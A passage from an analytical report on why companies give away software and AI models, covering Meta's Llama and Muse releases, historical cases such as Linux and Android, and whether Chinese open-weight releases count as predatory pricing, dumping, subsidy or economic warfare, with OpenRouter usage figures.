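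Kubernetes became the standard, and in 2018 Amazon began to offer it as a paid service. This limited the damage to Amazon, since its customers could now use Kubernetes without leaving. Many of them stayed because their data was already there. According to Synergy Research Group, Amazon held roughly a third of the cloud market in 2017 and still had about 30% at the end of 2024. Google's share rose from about 6% to 12% over the same period. Microsoft, which also offers Kubernetes, gained more than Google.

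Google Cloud's revenue grew to $43 billion in 2024, compared with $108 billion for Amazon's cloud. How much of Google's growth came from Kubernetes is unknown. The direct cost of Kubernetes to Google is also unknown, apart from items such as the $9 million in computing credits it promised the foundation in 2018. The larger cost was covering the losses of Google's cloud business, which lost $5.6 billion in 2020 alone and did not make an annual profit until 2023. Only a company with a very profitable main business could have paid for that.

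### Meta, from Llama to Muse

Advertising supplied about $161 billion of Meta's $165 billion revenue in 2024. Meta offered its first Llama language model to researchers in February 2023 and allowed most companies to use Llama 2 commercially that July. The Open Source Initiative refused to call Llama 2 open source because Meta restricted its use, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*. One restriction required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence, which affected very few companies other than Meta's largest rivals.

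In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version came close to the best closed models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained in an accompanying letter why openness suited the company. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for iPhones, and he didn't want Meta to depend on someone else's AI model in the same way. He expected outside developers to make Llama cheaper and more useful, as they had done with Meta's published data-centre designs. He also thought competitors were moving too fast for Meta to lose a lasting advantage by publishing one model. Publishing the model also didn't undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta didn't sell access to models.

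Nothing in those reasons requires harm to OpenAI or Google, although both companies charged for models that Llama resembled.

Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 an hour, the computing comes to about $62 million, a small expense for Meta, though that excludes salaries, failed experiments and smaller models. Zuckerberg announced in March 2025 that people had downloaded Llama models a billion times. Downloads are a poor measure of use, and Meta has published no estimate of what it gained.

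The strategy faltered when developers received Llama 4 badly in April 2025, and Meta never released the model's largest version. In July Zuckerberg wrote that more powerful AI would bring new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his statement a year earlier that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future".

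Meta then rebuilt its AI division and began a new series of models, called Muse, some of which it has published.

| Model | Announced in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | Closed at launch |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Published under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Published under Meta's own licence |

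The first Muse Spark ran in Meta's own apps, and only selected partners had API access. Fortune (2026) called this "even more proprietary" than rivals' paid models. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta said only that it hoped to open-source later versions. Four months later it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark. Patience (2026) notes in *Meta Reopens Its Models* that Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 five days after launching it as a closed model.

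Meta kept the promise with Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and extra safety training. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use it for free. Three days earlier, Meta had introduced two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), developers can use Muse Wonder through a programming interface or Meta's coding product, Muse Code, while Muse Wonder Full is available only to Muse Code subscribers. Meta therefore now sells access to its best models and publishes weaker ones.

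Meta has given several reasons for the changes. Alexandr Wang, who leads its AI work, said that the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, linked the return to open releases to the new division being "up and running", which suggests that the pause was partly due to rebuilding. The news site ot.gr (2026) blamed the original change on the reception of Llama 4.

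Money is probably also part of the explanation. In 2024 Zuckerberg could say that openness cost Meta nothing because it did not sell access to models. By October 2026 Meta was selling access, so publishing Muse Wonder would give other companies a product it charged for. Safety could explain why Meta holds back its strongest models. It doesn't explain the commercial limits in the licence for a model Meta considers safe to publish, but a wish to earn money from large users would.

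Meta's reasons for publishing open models have also shifted. Zuckerberg now writes of the need for American open models to beat foreign ones, and asks Washington to loosen restrictions on training data and distillation. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta also wants to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and to have a political argument for government support. Patience sees a way to reach people on hardware that Meta doesn't control. Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers, for instance, so Meta can reach users without a data centre. Kitson reports that Wang told Bloomberg he expected Chinese developers to use the model and welcomed that. The rivals Meta now talks about most openly are the Chinese companies that also publish weights.

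### What separated success from failure

A giveaway can succeed in two ways, by enriching the giver or by hurting the rival, and they do not always go together.

| Product given away | Where the giver earned money | Good enough to switch to? | Could the giver regain control? | Giver | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux (IBM) | Services, servers, business software | Yes, on servers | No | Gained | Sun declined; Microsoft grew |
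| Internet Explorer (Microsoft) | Windows | Yes, by about 1997 | Yes, it kept the code | Protected Windows for years | Netscape sold itself |
| Navigator code (Netscape) | Server software | Not until Firefox | No | Sold itself | Microsoft lost share years later |
| OpenOffice (Sun) | Servers and workstations | For light users | No | Declined and sold itself | Office kept growing |
| Android (Google) | Advertising, app sales | Yes | Yes, through closed apps | Gained greatly | Nokia and Microsoft lost; Apple prospered |
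| Kubernetes (Google) | Cloud computing | Yes | No | Probably gained | Amazon kept most of its share |
| Llama (Meta) | Advertising | Until Llama 4 | Yes, for later models | Unclear | Unclear |

Unlike the clearest losers, the clearest winners controlled a profitable complement to the product they gave away. Windows and Google's advertising business were hard to copy, so Microsoft and Google could capture the extra value created when a browser or a phone operating system became free. Netscape's servers had free competitors, and OpenOffice worked just as well on other companies' computers as on Sun's. Kubernetes falls between these extremes because it benefited Google's cloud but also the rival hosts Amazon and Microsoft.

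The free product also had to be good enough to be worth the trouble of switching. Internet Explorer took little of Navigator's market while it was visibly worse. OpenOffice could open a letter but might spoil a complicated spreadsheet. The companies that paid the most for Office relied on such spreadsheets, so price mattered most to users who had been paying little.

A firm with money in reserve had more time to reach that standard. Microsoft could spend $100 million a year on a browser it did not sell, and Google could lose billions on its cloud for years. Netscape had to change its plans within months of losing its browser income. Sun had no such reserve, because its main business was already losing money while it paid for OpenOffice. A government can subsidise a company, but it cannot so easily give it a profitable complement.

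A firm could benefit from opening a product even if it could not close it again. IBM did well from Linux although the licence prevented it from taking the code private. The ability to regain control did help Google keep what it had won, but a firm that openly tries to regain control may meet resistance. *Laws of Tech* gives the example of Wizards of the Coast, which published the core rules of its game *Dungeons & Dragons* under an open licence in 2000 to sell more rulebooks. When it tried to impose a more restrictive licence in 2022, other publishers organised against it and the company backed down.

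AI developers can regain control of a product they have opened more easily than software companies could. When Sun's successor neglected OpenOffice, volunteers could copy the code and improve it line by line. Outsiders can fine-tune a published AI model, but they need a large budget to train its successor. If the developer stops publishing, its users are left with a model that falls further behind newer ones. Meta could not recall Llama, but it regained control by keeping its next model private.

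These cases suggest that, among the Chinese developers, Alibaba is more likely than Moonshot to profit from a release. Alibaba is more like IBM or Google because it has a cloud business. Moonshot is closer to Netscape, since it mainly sells access to the same models it publishes.

Seven giveaways are too few to prove that any of these conditions is necessary. They are also famous because something dramatic happened to one of the companies in each case. A fair sample would include the many free programs that neither enriched their makers nor hurt other companies.

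### Where intent is on the record

Microsoft left the clearest evidence of wanting to weaken a rival. Gates's memo shows that he saw Netscape as a threat to Windows, and Jackson relied on internal messages when he found that Microsoft had set out to stop Navigator from becoming an alternative platform. The most famous line, about cutting off Netscape's "air supply", is less certain. Steven McGeady, an Intel executive, testified that Paul Maritz of Microsoft had said it, but Maritz denied this.

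The record shows that Google's aim with Android was defensive. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, testified in 2012 that the company had worried about Microsoft succeeding in phones. Another executive, Vic Gundotra, told developers in 2010 that without Android they would have faced a future with one company and one phone, plainly meaning Apple. Both men spoke after Android had succeeded, when it was convenient to describe it as protection against another company's monopoly.

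There is less evidence that the other firms meant to weaken a rival. Sun's managers attacked Microsoft in public for years, but Phipps describes the purchase of Star Division as a way to save money. The engineers behind Kubernetes have said Google needed to catch up with Amazon, which any competitor would want to do. The claim that IBM and Meta each meant to damage a particular company comes mainly from commentators who inferred the motive from who stood to lose. Raymond described an older case in which he thought the aim was explicit. In the 1980s, the computer maker DEC funded the X Window System, free software for displaying windows on a screen, to "reset the competition" before Sun's own version could become the standard.

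Much of what outsiders know about Microsoft's and Google's motives came from lawsuits, in which courts could require the companies to hand over internal messages and executives to testify under oath. No comparable record is public for DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba.

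## Predation, dumping, subsidy or economic warfare: what Chinese open releases are

Critics have described the Chinese labs' open releases as predatory pricing, dumping, unfair subsidy and economic warfare. Each accusation requires different evidence, and a release can do American labs a lot of harm without fitting any of them. Without internal messages from the Chinese labs, we can judge the releases only by the labs' public conduct and by what the accusations mean.

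### Predatory pricing

A company practises predatory pricing when it sells at a loss to drive out or discipline a rival and expects to recover the loss later by charging more. American courts take their test from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* A plaintiff must prove that the defendant priced below an appropriate measure of its costs and had a reasonable prospect of recouping its losses.

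The plaintiff in that case, Liggett, sold cheap generic cigarettes. It accused Brown & Williamson of selling generics at a loss to make Liggett raise its prices and stop drawing smokers away from expensive brands. The Court accepted that a jury could believe this was the plan, and that Brown & Williamson had sold below cost for about 18 months. Liggett still lost, because the Court saw no realistic way for Brown & Williamson to recover its losses. Hemphill and Weiser write in *Bringing Reality to the Law of Predatory Pricing* that such claims have since fallen into disuse, largely because of that decision.

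Whether a price of zero is below cost depends on which costs count. Supplying another copy of a model costs the developer almost nothing, so a free download roughly matches that cost. But free downloads earn back none of the cost of training. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Takshashila Institution in India, puts that cost at around $200 million for a frontier open-weight model.

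Recoupment is the harder part. Suppose a developer loses $200 million a year for three years, then keeps its next model closed and has two years to recover the money. At a discount rate of 10%, it needs about $381 million a year on top of its ordinary profit. But customers can keep using the last free model or switch to another developer's free model, which limits what the developer can charge for the new one. Published models become outdated, so a patient developer has some chance of recovering its losses, but only if its competitors stop publishing too.

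The Supreme Court considered a group version of this problem in *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986). American television makers claimed that Japanese manufacturers had conspired for two decades to sell below cost in the United States. The Court found the claim implausible, partly because each company would have had to bear losses for years while trusting the others to share an uncertain gain. Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek would face the same difficulty, because if three closed their models, the fourth could win users by staying open. A government might be able to hold such a group together, which is one reason the evidence of state direction matters.

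A company can also recover its losses on a different product, as Microsoft did by protecting Windows. This resembles predation if the company profits only because its rival has weakened. Alibaba's cloud income need not depend on weakening OpenAI, since customers pay to rent its servers to run Qwen even if OpenAI does well.

The test fits hosted access better, because customers pay for it. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, compared Kimi K2.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The two models had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index in January 2026, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. A price a quarter of a rival's may still cover the seller's costs. Outsiders can check whether Kimi's does, because its developer, Moonshot, publishes the weights. If independent hosts that pay market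 rates for chips and power make money at the same price, Moonshot is probably not serving customers at a loss.

### Dumping

Under the World Trade Organization's Anti-Dumping Agreement, a company dumps a product when it exports the product for less than its "normal value", usually the price in the exporting country. The importing country may charge a duty of up to the difference if it also finds that the dumped imports have injured its own industry or threaten to.

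Open weights are free both in China and abroad, so the usual comparison of home and export prices shows no difference. When a company sells below cost at home, though, investigators may disregard those sales and calculate a normal value from the cost of production plus overheads and profit. For Chinese goods, the US Commerce Department usually estimates the cost from prices in another country. But a model's cost per copy depends on the number of downloads. A model that cost $200 million to train comes to $200 a copy after a million downloads and $20 after ten million.

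A more basic obstacle is that the agreement covers only goods. American customs officers have collected duties on solar panels since 2012, but a downloaded file does not pass through a port. Hosted access is a service, and the WTO has no anti-dumping rules for services.

People often use "dumping" more loosely, to mean a government-backed flood of cheap products. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's self-published essay *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI*, Peter Burns writes that the free models work "a bit like product dumping", except that the effect is permanent. He is right that a published file, unlike a shipment of cheap steel, doesn't run out. But for the same reason, the developer can never raise the price of what it has published.

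### Strategic subsidy

In 1985 the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed how a government can raise its country's income by subsidising an exporter. Suppose a Chinese firm and an American firm sell the same product in Brazil. The product costs nothing to make, and its price is 100 minus the total number of units sold. Each firm chooses its quantity, taking the other's as given. Without a subsidy, each sells 33.3 units at a price of 33.3 and earns 1,111.

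Now the Chinese government promises its firm 25 for every unit it sells. The Chinese firm raises its output to 50 units, the American firm cuts back to 25, and the price falls to 25. The Chinese firm collects 1,250 from Brazilian buyers. The subsidy only moves money within China, so the country as a whole gains 139, while the American firm's earnings drop to 625.

That subsidy leaves China better off than any other would in this example. If the government pays 100 a unit, the price falls to zero and the American firm sells nothing. But the Chinese firm then earns nothing from buyers, and China is 1,111 worse off than with no subsidy. A government that paid that much would have to value the American firm's loss for its own sake, or expect to earn the money back on something else.

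Open weights resemble a free product, so a subsidy for them fits Brander and Spencer's account only if it wins Chinese firms foreign sales of something they charge for, such as hosted access, cloud computing or chips. Their account also requires the American firm to cut back when its rival expands. If it responds with a better model instead, the subsidy may gain China nothing.

Trade law defines a subsidy more broadly, as a financial contribution from a government that benefits particular firms or industries. Government money for computing would probably qualify, but permission to publish would not, because it involves no financial contribution.

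### Economic warfare

"Economic warfare" has no agreed legal definition, but it usually means a state's use of economic means to weaken another state. Britain, for example, set up a Ministry of Economic Warfare in 1939 to deprive Germany of supplies through blockade. The state must act and must intend the harm, but it need not make a profit or sell anything below cost.

One way to judge a policy's aim is to ask whether the government would keep it even if it didn't harm the other country. Britain would have had no use for a blockade that left Germany fully supplied. But a government that supports open models so that its own factories can use AI would continue even if OpenAI lost no customers.

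| Accusation | Who acts | What the accuser must show | How free weights fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predatory pricing | A seller | A price below cost and a likely later recovery of the loss | Poorly, because published copies stay free |
| Dumping | An exporter | Goods sold abroad below their home price or cost, and injury to an industry | Poorly, because the home price is also zero and no goods cross a border |
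| Strategic subsidy | A government | Support that wins its firms profits from foreign rivals | Only if the firms profit from something else |
| Economic warfare | A government | Economic action meant to weaken another state | Depends on the government's aim |

### What Chinese governments pay for and permit

Chinese cities help AI companies pay for computing, and Sun (2026) described three such programmes in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*. In March 2025 Shenzhen gave about 40 firms nearly 200 million yuan in vouchers, with a limit of 10 million each. The Yizhuang development zone in Beijing offers 100 million yuan a year and Hangzhou 250 million. The three programmes total about $77 million, spread over many companies. That is less than half of what Kotasthane and colleagues estimate it costs to train one frontier model.

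The terms of the vouchers suggest that the cities want firms to buy Chinese hardware. Yizhuang refunds 40% of a firm's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30% if it doesn't, up to 20 million yuan. Hangzhou's rates are 30% and 20%. Sun mentions no extra payment for publishing weights.

Cheap electricity also lowers costs. Luong reports that the provinces of Gansu and Guizhou and the region of Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as half. Burns generalises this to say that China halves AI firms' energy costs, but the offers apply to data centres in those places, which were running at only 20–30% of capacity. If electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of running a model, halving the power bill lowers the total by only 5%.

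China's central government has tried to make computing cheaper by organising how data centres are used. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, describes a national network that lets companies use idle data centres, and a programme begun in 2022 that moves heavy computing to western provinces with plentiful energy. The government also took more control over where data centres are built, because local officials had been building them without checking demand or the power supply. These measures look more like an attempt to limit waste than a coordinated offensive.

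According to Luong, local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in developing open-source AI. But the state also subsidises Chinese customers who pay for hosted access, and it buys model licences itself. These payments help developers charge for their work, which a government trying to drive the price of AI to zero would have little reason to do.

The largest state spending supports AI developers only indirectly. Kotasthane and colleagues put China's state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 at more than $150 billion. They also argue that capital controls keep household savings in state-dominated banks, which supply cheap credit to favoured industries. Such support lets companies survive losses that private investors might not tolerate. But it went to both closed and open developers, so it cannot by itself explain why a company published its weights.

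There is no public evidence that Beijing ordered any of the main releases. Kotasthane and colleagues found no evidence that the party-state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They suggest that R1's warm reception abroad persuaded the government to support openness instead of restricting it. Sun puts more weight on the state's influence, but also thinks that companies follow its priorities without being ordered to, because subsidies make this profitable.

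Permission is easier to establish. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must register with the internet regulator and submit a security assessment of more than 100 pages. By the end of 2025, 748 services had done so. Registration covers services inside China and doesn't license companies to publish weights abroad, but it means officials know the developers well. Beijing has also shown it will intervene. In April 2026 it ordered Meta and the AI company Manus to undo a $2 billion takeover, even though Manus had moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore.

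By the time Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, the government had the means to object. That month the Commerce Ministry was reportedly asking companies whether foreigners should still be able to download their models freely. Beijing knowingly let the release go ahead. It is less clear that it did so with DeepSeek's R1 eighteen months earlier.

### What the policy documents say

Chinese support for open technology is older than the present companies. A government-funded project in the early 2000s tried to replace Microsoft Windows with a Chinese version of Linux, and Luong sees the same wish for independence in later operating-system and code-hosting projects. The 2017 national AI plan promoted open-source platforms.

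The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) gave this more detail, calling for rewards for open-source contributions, suggesting that universities count such work towards students' degrees, and setting the goal of "internationally influential open-source projects". They also describe AI as an "international public good" and promise more fiscal support for the field. A later guideline, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, aims for a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem.

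The 15th Five-Year Plan continues in the same direction. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government pledges to reduce computing costs for small and medium-sized firms, strengthen the open-source ecosystem and "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". The plan is open about competing with other countries, but Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls its tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

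China's president, Xi Jinping, spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. The introduction to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments, describes the launch and the speech as "seemingly coordinated". They may have been, but a company has its own reasons to announce a new model just before the country's largest AI event.

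Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thought the popularity of Chinese open models gave Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She also saw pressure against open releases, since training is getting more expensive and stronger models are riskier to release.

The stated aims in these documents' passages on AI and open source are growth, self-reliance and influence abroad. Weakening American companies is not among them. This is only modest evidence against such an aim, because a government that had one would be unlikely to publish it. But anyone who cites the AI Plus policy or Xi's speech as proof of economic warfare needs other evidence of a hostile purpose.

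Luong makes the fullest case that the releases are part of a national strategy, which works through two "loops". In the first, developers around the world download Chinese models and improve them, which attracts more users. In the second, Chinese factories, warehouses and robots use the models and produce data that helps to train better ones. Luong reports that the number of Chinese open models in Epoch AI's database grew from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025 as state support increased. American open models rose from 213 to 622, so some of the Chinese growth must reflect a boom in both countries.

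Kotasthane and colleagues read *Two Loops* as describing a deliberate doctrine. Luong is more careful, and calls it "an open question" whether China prefers openness or adopted it out of necessity. The two loops would benefit China even if American labs lost nothing, so the strategy meets the test for industrial policy and shows little sign of economic warfare.

### Why the companies publish

Kotasthane and colleagues offer five explanations for the releases, which can all be partly true.

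| Explanation | Evidence they give | Does it require a wish to harm American labs? |
|---|---|---|
| Training costs less in China | DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 to train R1 | No |
| Releases bring prestige | R1's effect on American share prices; Xi's speech | No |
| Free models undermine American labs' revenue | Closed labs depend on charging for access | Yes, if it is the motive and not just the result |
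| China can absorb the cost | Cheap capital, guidance funds, computing vouchers | No |
| Wider use of AI raises demand for what China sells | Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 34% in the September 2025 quarter | No |

In the first explanation, DeepSeek's $294,000 covers only the last stage of training R1, and the base model had already cost several million dollars more. Kotasthane and colleagues acknowledge that the first and fourth explanations are also in tension, because a country doesn't need much money to give away something cheap.

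They call the releases "overdetermined", meaning that there are more reasons for them than necessary. They think this makes the practice more durable but not permanent, and they expect China to start gradually restricting its models from about late 2028. It also makes the releases weak evidence for any one motive. If four other reasons would be enough to explain the releases, nobody can infer a wish to harm American labs from them alone.

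The companies' leaders explain open releases in different ways, and Kotasthane and colleagues have collected their statements. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said in 2024 that open source was "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and that it earned the company respect. In March 2024, before Moonshot had published its Kimi models, its founder, Yang Zhilin, said that publishing a leading model "would very likely be irrational", though laggards might do it to stir things up. In August 2025, after Moonshot had started publishing, he described openness as a mixture of belief and tactics. He thought it could bring customers, such as a start-up that trains a legal assistant on top of Kimi.

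Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, expects open models to increase demand for computing, which Alibaba sells. He has also said companies that only develop models struggle to make money from open source. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, said Chinese firms "cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share". Lee's explanation resembles Lerner and Tirole's account of why trailing firms open their products. Executives may make their reasons sound better than they are, but Yang and Lee admitted weakness, which makes their explanations more believable.

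A new company also gains from being noticed. Luong points out that popular open models helped Moonshot and MiniMax attract engineers, investors and customers. MiniMax raised $619 million when it went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its shares doubled on the first day.

Foreign distrust gives Chinese companies another reason to publish their weights. A European bank that refuses to send documents to a server in Beijing may still accept a Chinese model it can run itself. Luong notes that Chinese hosting carries a privacy risk and that some businesses prefer American models for security reasons. A Chinese company that sold only hosted access might sell nothing to such customers, so publishing the weights gives up less revenue than it seems to.

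Many observers think Chinese labs publish their models' weights because American export controls have left them short of chips to serve customers. Training a model takes a fixed number of chips for weeks or months, while serving it takes more chips as the number of users grows. A lab could therefore have enough chips to build a good model but too few to sell access to it widely, and publishing the weights would let others run the model for users.

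Kotasthane and colleagues reject this as the main cause. They point out that Chinese data centres have idle capacity and that Alibaba, which has the most computing power in China, also publishes the most. Alibaba's example shows that a company can have other reasons to publish, but scarcity may still be a reason for a smaller company such as Moonshot. Chinese data centres could also have idle capacity but too few suitable chips for a model with trillions of weights.

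Competition inside China, which Lin (2026) calls brutal in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, adds to the pressure. Chinese companies had registered 820 language models by early 2026, according to Kotasthane and colleagues. Tsai recalled that after DeepSeek's breakthrough, Alibaba's AI team cancelled its holidays and slept at the office until it had a competitive model. When one company offers a good model for free, its Chinese rivals find it hard to charge for theirs.

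State support and domestic rivalry can produce cheap exports without a plan to hurt anyone, as Kotasthane and colleagues think happened with solar panels and electric cars. They suggest that Beijing may have recognised the political value of open models and encouraged a trend it did not start. This explanation fits the evidence better than a single plan does, because the government's clearest endorsements came after DeepSeek's success.

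### The dispute over the label

Some critics object mainly to how Chinese companies made the models. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) describes a familiar sequence in which Beijing steals technology, subsidises its own producers, shuts out foreign competitors and floods the world market. According to the version carried by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Chinese models undermine American investment "not just by ordinary competition, but by theft". The theft it refers to is distillation, and its evidence includes Kimi K3's tendency to identify itself as Anthropic's Claude.

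Jared Dunnmon, a former Pentagon technology official, makes a similar charge in *China's AI Heist*, published in Foreign Affairs in May 2026. He describes locally run open-weight models as a new front in the contest between the United States and China. Capable models once needed giant data centres, but smaller ones can now answer questions, write code and act for a user on a laptop or phone, without sending data to a server. A closed lab cannot win back this use by matching a Chinese company's price for hosted access, because the user no longer needs a provider.

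Dunnmon's subtitle attributes the unauthorised distillation to Beijing, but the specific accusations are against companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building a platform to distil American models while avoiding detection. If he is right, Moonshot broke Anthropic's terms and perhaps the law. The distillation would be an act of the Chinese state only if officials ordered it, paid for it or knowingly protected it.

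Distillation is also a separate issue from giving the model away. A free model developed without distillation would take just as many customers from Anthropic. And if distillation made Kimi K3 cheap to build, Moonshot had less loss to recover and needed less subsidy, which weakens the case that the release was predatory pricing.

Burns argues most directly that Chinese open releases are "economic warfare". He believes China is releasing free models to cut off the revenue that pays for American labs' training, slow the labs down and eventually overtake them. He answers the objection that prices always fall as a technology matures by arguing that in economic warfare "timing is the weapon". He says it would be ordinary for margins to collapse in 2032, after the labs had earned back their investment, but a collapse now would come in the middle of a building boom that depends on those margins.

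This explains well why the damage could be large, but it doesn't show that Beijing chose the timing. Moonshot and Z.ai published strong models in 2026 because that was when the models were ready, and Burns cites no Chinese document or official describing the aim he attributes to the government.

American technology companies have mostly treated the releases as competition. CEPA's *America’s AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell, IBM and others signed a joint letter against a ban on open weights. The signatories distinguished distillation from unlawful copying and wanted "targeted" legal remedies for the copying. Sobolik, who criticizes the letter in *America’s NIMBY Problem*, counts more than 200 signatories and complains that it never mentions China. He adds that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would treat distillation as a breach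 of terms of use and leave it to the courts.

Nvidia and Dell sell the hardware that open models run on, so they have a commercial interest in the view they take. OpenAI's signature a few days later is stronger evidence, because free Chinese models compete with its products. Still, a company can oppose a ban without thinking its competitors have behaved fairly.

War on the Rocks makes a similar distinction. It notes that every AI lab, including American ones, uses distillation, and that the abuse is obtaining another company's outputs by fraud. *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, dismisses the American complaints as an attempt to scare customers away.

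Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, expects China's free models to draw countries towards Chinese chips, cloud services and future releases. She thinks the choice of "contraband or free competition" misses this gain. She compares the models to Huawei's network equipment, which foreign customers could buy with cheap Chinese state credit. In 2006 another Chinese company, ZTE, offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion on such terms. Ethiopia got its network, but had to split a follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power. Sharma concedes that dependence on the models is weak so far, since a ministry can still move to an American one within months.

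Her account and Burns's lead to different expectations. If Beijing mainly wants closed American labs to lose revenue, it should welcome free American models such as Meta's Muse Spark Open, which also push prices down. If it wants countries to depend on Chinese technology, it should see those models as competition. The higher refunds for Chinese chips fit the second aim much better. So does Beijing's interest in limiting foreign downloads, since limits would ease the pressure on the closed labs.

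On the public record, the Chinese state subsidises the industry, encourages openness and knowingly permits the releases. Calling this economic warfare implies that its purpose is to inflict losses on American labs. Evidence that a company received a subsidy only for publishing its weights would strengthen the charge, and an official paper naming those losses as an aim would largely prove it, but neither has emerged.

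## Whether open releases have taken business from closed AI labs

Chinese open models can take customers from American labs whether or not Beijing wants them to, so the third premise has to be judged on sales and prices. Use of the open models has grown enormously since January 2025. Anthropic's quarterly revenue also grew about thirtyfold between early 2025 and the spring of 2026. Both could grow because the whole market was expanding. It is hard to estimate what the closed labs would have earned without free competitors.

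### What the usage figures count

Most claims that Chinese models have overtaken American ones rest on data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one account. In late 2025, OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported that Chinese open models had risen from 1.2% to nearly 30% of the marketplace's tokens in about a year. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* wrongly presented this as a share of worldwide use.

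Chinese labs' share kept rising, reaching 52% of the tokens among OpenRouter's nine largest vendors in April 2026, according to CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026). Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that by July the five most-used models were all Chinese. Tunguz counted open models from every country and found that they handled 69.1% of the tokens.

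These percentages describe a small and unusual part of the market. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) put OpenRouter at 1–2% of the world's tokens, with a bias towards open models. A company that uses only Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic, and people who chat with ChatGPT don't appear in the data. The ranking also counts free use, and Dataconomy reported that developer tools had offered a MiniMax model for free, which raised its token count without a sale. Some of the Chinese tokens may have gone to closed models, because Xiaomi and MiniMax were withholding the weights of their flagship models in the spring of 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026).

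A vendor can lose share while its sales rise. In the year to April 2026, total tokens in CodeSOTA's data grew 11.1-fold and the Chinese share rose from 15% to 52%. Everyone else's share fell from 85% to 48%, but their tokens still grew more than sixfold.

CodeSOTA also estimates that premium vendors charge 10 to 30 times as much per token. If every closed token cost 10 times as much as an open one, the closed models in Tunguz's count, which had 30.9% of the tokens, would account for 82% of the spending. At 30 times the price, they would account for 93%.

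Downloads are a less direct measure of revenue. VC Cafe's *Why Open Source AI From China Is Eating Silicon Valley's Lunch* (2025) quotes the Financial Times on a study by MIT and Hugging Face, which found that new Chinese open models received 17% of downloads over a year, compared with 15.8% for American ones. But a model downloaded once may be used by a million people or by nobody. Closed models can't be downloaded, so the study compares Chinese open models only with other open models. Derivatives show more commitment than downloads, because someone had to train them. BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead* reports that 63% of new fine-tuned models are based on Chinese models. But many published derivatives are experiments, and their makers may never have considered paying for a closed model.

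Surveys of established companies show much less use of open models than OpenRouter's data does. Menlo Ventures, a venture firm that has invested heavily in Anthropic, surveyed American companies in late 2025 and found that open models accounted for 11% of their language-model use, down from 19% a year earlier. Chinese open models accounted for about 1%. Menlo has an interest in the result, and the survey came before the strong Chinese releases of 2026. Even so, large companies are probably far behind the start-ups and individual programmers who use OpenRouter in adopting open models.

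### The 80% claim

ciw.news' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains* calculates that 16–24% of start-ups pitching to Andreessen Horowitz use Chinese models. Many articles repeat a figure of 80% for American AI start-ups in general. That figure comes from Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, who was talking to The Economist in 2025 about companies that pitch to it. He meant 80% of those that use open models, which he later said were only 20–30% of new applicants.

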